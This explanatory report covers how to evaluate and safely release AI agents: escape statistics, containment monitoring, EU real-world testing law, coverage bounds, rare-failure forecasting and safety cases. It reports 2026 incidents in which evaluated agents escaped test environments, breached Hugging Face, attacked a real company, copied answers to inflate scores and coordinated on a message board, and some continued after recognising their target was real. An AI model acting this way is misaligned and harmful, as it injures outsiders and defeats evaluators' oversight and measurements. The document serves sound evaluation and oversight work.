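A few hundred failed escape attempts offer little reassurance. If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is still about 1%, which would mean about ten escapes in an evaluation with 1,000 runs. To be 95% confident that the chance of any escape in those 1,000 runs is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 58,000 attempts, all of them failures. This calculation assumes that runs are independent, which is false if an agent can tell the others how it got out.

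Evaluators therefore also need to be able to stop an agent that finds a way out of the test environment. Anthropic has added a program that watches for attempts to probe or leave the environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and it now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access.

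OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after studying the same incident, which makes this weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works. The independent investigation can't settle the matter, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days in total at OpenAI for the investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

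The wording of the prompt matters too. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network and the agent can get online. But an agent that believes it has no access may conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the simulation.

An agent is also more likely to look for a way out when its task is impossible. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic and AISI now want evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before using it. Running a scripted solution can reveal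 a faulty task, so it also helps protect outsiders.

### What an escaped run measures

When an agent acts outside a test's intended boundary, the result doesn't measure what the evaluator meant to measure. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and the agent attacked the real one. Its success there doesn't show that it could have solved the practice problem, because the real company's defences may have been much weaker.

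In OpenAI's evaluation, the scorer accepted a correct answer no matter how the agent had found it. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. If a model solved the other 700 without copying and then copied the answers to those 198, its score would rise from 78% to 100% without any improvement in the skill under test. As with the leaked answers in BrowseComp, the evaluator should fix the flaw that allowed the copying and repeat the affected runs instead of marking them as failures.

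An escaped run can still show how an agent behaves when it has reason to think its target is real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, but continued. Mythos 5 reasoned itself out of the same conclusion. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario, which might explain the difference. Anthropic is rerunning the models with specific changes to the environment, which should help separate the two explanations.

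### Permission under EU law

The EU's AI Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 60 governs such tests for high-risk systems, and Article 61 sets the rules for consent. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 60 covered the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. These rules would apply to an agent that chooses a café's staff, but normally not to one that only sets drink prices.

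The table gives the main conditions in the 2024 version.

| Subject | What Articles 60 and 61 require |
|---|---|
| Plan | The developer submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the country of the test |
| Approval | The authority approves the test and the plan. Thirty days without an answer count as approval, unless national law doesn't allow this |
| Duration | No longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend this by up to six months after notifying the authority and explaining why |
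| Consent | Participants agree in advance, after learning about the test's purpose, conditions, length and possible inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason |
| Reversibility | The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
| Incidents | The developer reports serious incidents to the authority and acts at once to limit the harm, or else suspends or ends the test |

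The police can sometimes test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards.

The EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026). The regulation allows real-world testing of more than Annex III systems, as the law firm Abreu Advogados explains in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A developer planning a trial should therefore check the conditions in the table against the amended text.

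Under the 2024 timetable, Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments postpone the obligations for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A developer who wants to run a trial before that date should ask the national authority which testing rules already apply.

These conditions protect participants but affect what a test can show. The time limit can leave out seasonal events, and the consent requirement can make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose 40% of customers refuse to take part, and the agent would succeed with 60% of those who refuse and 80% of those who agree. The trial would then show an 80% success rate, although the rate among all customers would be 72%.

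Developers may have to change a test so that the agent's actions can be reversed. For example, if an agent rejects a job applicant, the developer can reverse the decision only while the job is open. The employer would therefore have to wait to fill the job until a person had checked the rejections.

### Consent, control and harm

CRUX, the 2026 incidents and a trial under the EU rules differ in how much say outsiders have.

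| | CRUX | The 2026 incidents | A trial under Articles 60 and 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consented? | The researchers. Apple heard about the results afterwards | None of the outsiders | The participants, with approval from an authority |
| Who could stop the test? | The researchers. Apple could also reject the app | The evaluators, if they noticed | The developer and the authority. Each participant can also withdraw |
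| Who bore the harm? | Apple's reviewers, who spent time on the app | The organisations the agents entered, and people the agents approached | Mainly the participants, though the developer is liable for damage under existing law |

The harm in CRUX was small, and Apple's reviewers check strangers' apps every day. But a thousand such tests would be a real burden, and Apple couldn't refuse tests it didn't know about. In Project Vend, by contrast, the customers knew that an AI ran the shop and could buy their drinks elsewhere.

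The EU rules give outsiders much more control, but only when a developer plans to test a system in the real world. Anthropic and OpenAI thought their agents couldn't reach anybody, so they would have seen no reason to seek anyone's consent. The rules also require consent only from people who take part in a test. The maintainer who refused the malicious code had never agreed to take part, and a company whose passwords an agent steals isn't a participant either.

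The power to stop a test is useful only if the person who has it understands what is happening. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they didn't see the alert as a reason to stop it. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who must respond to such an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

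## Reading a result when the environment is incomplete

Isolating a test protects people outside it but excludes some conditions the agent will meet in deployment. A developer can still put an upper bound on the agent's overall failure rate, as long as the bound allows for failures under conditions the test couldn't produce.

### A limit that more runs can't lower

Let u be the share of deployment situations that the environment can't produce, and U the upper bound on the failure rate in those it can. Nobody has seen the agent in the missing situations, so it might fail in all of them. The only bound on the overall failure rate is therefore

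(1 − u)U + u.

Suppose each run is one request from a customer or supplier, the agent handles 300 of them without a failure, and u is 5%. The zero-failure bound gives a U of 0.99%, so the overall bound is 0.95 × 0.99% + 5%, or about 5.9%. With 3,000 runs without a failure, the overall bound is 5.1%, and more runs can't bring it below 5%.

This is the worst case. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives a more general form, in which a model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy in situations with enough data and its accuracy in all the others. If the developer knew that the shop's agent fails in at most a fifth of the missing situations, the bound would be 1.9%, but evidence for that failure rate has to come from outside the environment.

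u also depends on how many requests a run contains. If 5% of requests are missing from the simulator and the shop receives 20 independent requests a month, 64% of months include at least one missing request. A bound for whole months therefore requires a much more complete simulator than a bound for single requests.

An owner can lower u without improving the simulator by narrowing what the agent may do. Suppose requests for contracts and jobs make up three of the five missing percentage points, and the owner sends all of these requests to a person. The agent then handles the remaining 97% of requests, and the simulator lacks 2 of those 97 points. This lowers u to 2.1% (2/97) and the overall bound to 3.0%, which extra runs alone could not have done.

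The restriction works only if something recognises the excluded requests. If one in ten of them still reaches the agent, the bound is 3.3%. The agents in Project Vend responded enthusiastically to the onion contract, so an owner shouldn't rely on the agent to notice that a request is a contract. Ordering software that rejects any delivery date more than two weeks away would have blocked the January onions regardless of the agent's judgement.

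### Estimating the missing share

To estimate u, the developer needs a pilot with real requests. If the environment was finished before the pilot began, the developer can count the pilot requests that the environment couldn't have produced. If there were 9 in 300, the estimate of u would be 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%.

The developer will then want to add those nine requests to the simulator. Repeating the count will then give zero, but the simulator may still lack many kinds of request that didn't occur in the pilot. The Good–Turing estimate, I. J. Good's 1953 method for new kinds of failure, also works for new kinds of situation. If 12 kinds of request occurred exactly once among the 300, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 12/300, or 4%.

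This works because a request whose kind occurred only once in the pilot would have been new to a developer who had seen the other 299. This is true of 12 of the 300 requests, or 4%.

An estimate from 300 requests is imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence, the error with n observations is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n).

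For n = 300 this is 30 percentage points, so under the guarantee, the true share could be as high as 34%. Typical errors are much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.61/n, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 4.5 points here. That is still larger than the 4% estimate, so putting 4% into the formula doesn't give the developer a reliable bound.

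Li and colleagues get a tighter bound by accounting for how much the observations vary. They tested it on records of coding agents that contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When a cheaper, less reliable labeller judged most of the sessions, the procedure needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions.

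The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides requests into kinds. Pal and colleagues divided recordings from motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 78 kinds by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The finer division increased the share of situations with too little data. Broad kinds make u look small but can hide the problem in U. If "refund request" is one kind, the developer will count it as covered even if no simulated customer presents a forged receipt.

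### When the pilot stops being representative

Good–Turing assumes that the pilot's requests are independent and come from the same distribution as later ones. Customers who exploit the agent break both assumptions. A forged set of board papers may not appear in the pilot, but once one customer uses it to get free goods, others will copy the trick, so the agent's failure makes such requests more frequent.

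Software testers have studied a similar problem. *STADS* (2018) treats test inputs like animals that an ecologist samples, and uses the rare ones to estimate how much remains undiscovered. This method fails in greybox fuzzing, where a program builds new test inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, because the chance of finding a particular bug then rises during the test. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that the usual estimators then substantially understate the risk, and that a test may have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach an acceptable level.

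Changing conditions cause errors even if every customer is honest, because a new season or product can bring questions that nobody has asked yet. If the developer knows how the mix of requests will change, the extended method by Li and colleagues can reweight the observations. Otherwise the developer needs a new pilot.

### From a thousand uses to a million

Even in a complete environment, a test may be too small to reveal failures that will occur at the scale of deployment. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests, and much rarer failures may never occur in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from how close each test request came to causing one.

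A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refuses once may still have a small probability p of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate p for each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score tends to follow a straight line when plotted against that score. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

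Suppose that one test request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in the number of requests has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 for 10,000 requests, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million. The riskiest of a million requests would then have a p of about 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or 6.5%, compared with about 0.01% for the riskiest of a thousand.

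Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in n requests, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even when no single request is likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

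The average error over all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in place of the probability of any harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer directly. For a shop agent, the developer would have to replay each request many times, as Andon Labs did 25 times for one song request. Doing this for a thousand requests would be expensive, and 25 replays are too few to measure a probability of one in a million.

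Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tried the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen for its large error.

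They explain that the forecast holds only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test contains the riskiest kinds of request. If one prompt in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred. The forecast would then describe only the other kinds, because extrapolation can extend a test to a larger scale but can't make up for missing coverage.

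Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They suggest checking such a model with measurements not used in its training, because a model can learn to score well without becoming safer.

### Failures that happen together

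Suppose an owner runs 100 shops with the same agent, and each shop has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the shops fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is less than one in ten million. But if every failure has a shared cause, such as a forged invoice sent to all the shops, there is a 1% chance each month that all 100 fail together. The average is one failed shop a month in both cases, so the owner can't learn which case applies by testing a single shop.

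The real risk is probably in between. If a tenth of each shop's failures come from shared causes, the owner has about a 1.2% chance each year of losing all 100 shops in the same month. Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together because the same message can mislead them all and they share any faulty update.

A hundred shops that run for a month without a problem may provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations, because the agents in them may affect each other. Li and colleagues leave groups of interacting agents to future work because a tester would first have to establish how the agents depend on each other.

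A developer can test for shared failures by sending the same unusual message to many simulated shops at once. The owner can also install updates in a few shops first and have an ordinary program check each invoice against the orders. A second agent that runs on the same model is a weaker check, as the manager in Project Vend showed.

### Weighing severity

All of these rates give every failure the same weight, whether the shop loses a can of cola or the whole business. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of each poorly covered kind of situation by a weight for its consequences. Suppose the simulator is missing 5% of requests: 4.9% are odd requests that can cost the shop at most $10 each, and 0.1% are contracts that can cost $50,000 each. The worst-case expected loss per request is $0.49 from the odd requests and $50 from the contracts. The owner should therefore exclude contracts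 first, although they make up only a fiftieth of the missing requests.

Li and colleagues point out that sampling can't bound the expected harm from unseen failures if the possible harm has no limit. An event can be too rare to appear in any test and still dominate the average because it does so much harm. The owner therefore needs a way to cap the harm that works even if the agent fails.

### A short safety case

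A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It includes a claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and possible "defeaters", which are findings that would undermine the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe only under certain constraints from claims based on what the system can do. A spending limit, for example, supports the first kind of claim.

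Suppose an owner wants to try an agent in one shop for three months, with a bank account that allows $500 of payments a month. The main claim is that the agent's decisions will cost the owner no more than $1,500. Three other claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than $500 a month | The bank refused 40 test payments over the limit, including large sums split into small ones | The agent can spend only from this account | An employee pays a supplier at the agent's request and claims the money back |
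| The agent can't run up debts | Every supplier has agreed in writing to take only prepaid orders | Nobody else can hold the shop to the agent's promises | A customer enforces a contract that the agent accepted |
| The agent can't raise its own limit | Only the owner's login can change the limit | The agent never obtains that login | The agent finds the password in an old email |

These defeaters are realistic. The agent at the Stockholm café regularly asked a barista to pay for purchases, and the onion contract could have created a debt without the agent paying anything.

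The argument doesn't use the 300 clean runs, because the limit should hold even if the agent fails at everything. The runs would support a separate claim, that the actual loss will usually be much smaller. The main claim covers only money, so an illegal job offer would need its own argument, for instance that the agent cannot contact applicants.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a much larger safety case for an agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. Many of the case's defeaters would be fatal to an argument that the agent is unable to do harm, but they matter less in this case because it relies heavily on controls. One defeater is that two claims depend on the same indirect test method, so a flaw in the method would weaken both. Another is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they continue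 to use the agent. This defeater remains open, and according to the paper, more evidence can't resolve it.

Critics object that a developer who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that writing a safety case is an example of motivated reasoning, and lists confirmation bias, overconfidence and groupthink among the likely distortions. It recommends searching systematically for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. Writing down the assumptions also helps, because other people can then challenge them. An outsider can check whether a supplier really refuses to give credit much more easily than whether "we tested the agent thoroughly" is true.

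This answer is only partly convincing if the developer also chooses the defeaters. People are likely to overlook the same things when they criticise an argument as when they wrote it, and a long table of resolved objections can make a weak case look thorough. The search for defeaters is more credible if someone who gains nothing from the release does it, and if the final document includes the objections that nobody could answer.

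### Releasing a little at a time

In a limited release, real customers bring the agent situations that the simulator lacks. An owner might open one shop, then ten, then a hundred. The release is better evidence if the developer first writes down how often they expect the agent to fail and how many unfamiliar requests they expect it to receive.

Williams and colleagues fixed their ChatGPT forecasts before looking at the real results, so they could check whether new kinds of misbehaviour had appeared and whether known kinds had become more or less common as predicted. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, their simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. An older test, based on prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories.

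If the agent handles 1,000 independent real requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3% for customers like those in the trial. Because the requests are real, the bound doesn't have to be adjusted for situations missing from a simulator, but it assumes the owner would have noticed every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The first shop may also be too small to attract organised fraud, so success there doesn't guarantee success across a hundred shops.

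Jones and colleagues suggest continuing their forecasts after release. The highest failure probability seen so far would show how close the agent is to a failure, and the forecast line would show how much longer it could run at low risk. Data from new requests would also correct the forecast if the original test had made it too low.

The owner should decide before the release what will trigger withdrawal, because withdrawing the agent will be harder once the shop is making money. One severe failure, such as an illegal job offer, should be enough. For minor failures, the owner should set a threshold. If the claimed failure rate is 1%, an agent that meets it should produce about three failures in 300 requests and has only about a 3% chance of producing seven or more. Seven would therefore be a reasonable trigger, although over twelve such batches the same agent would still have about a one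 in three chance of reaching it at least once. The owner could respond first by having a person approve every payment while someone investigates.

Too many unfamiliar requests should also trigger a suspension, even if the agent handles them well. If the developer assumed that 5% of requests would be of kinds the simulator lacks (u = 5%), about 15 of 300 should be. If 23 or more are, the assumption and the bound that depends on it are probably wrong. The owner should also suspend the agent when the safety case no longer describes the shop, for example because a supplier has started to offer credit or the developer has replaced the model.

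One named person should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, and someone must be ready to take over its open orders. A repair alone shouldn't be enough to return the agent to service, since Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the software fix. The agent should first pass new tests that include the situation in which it failed, then restart in a single shop.
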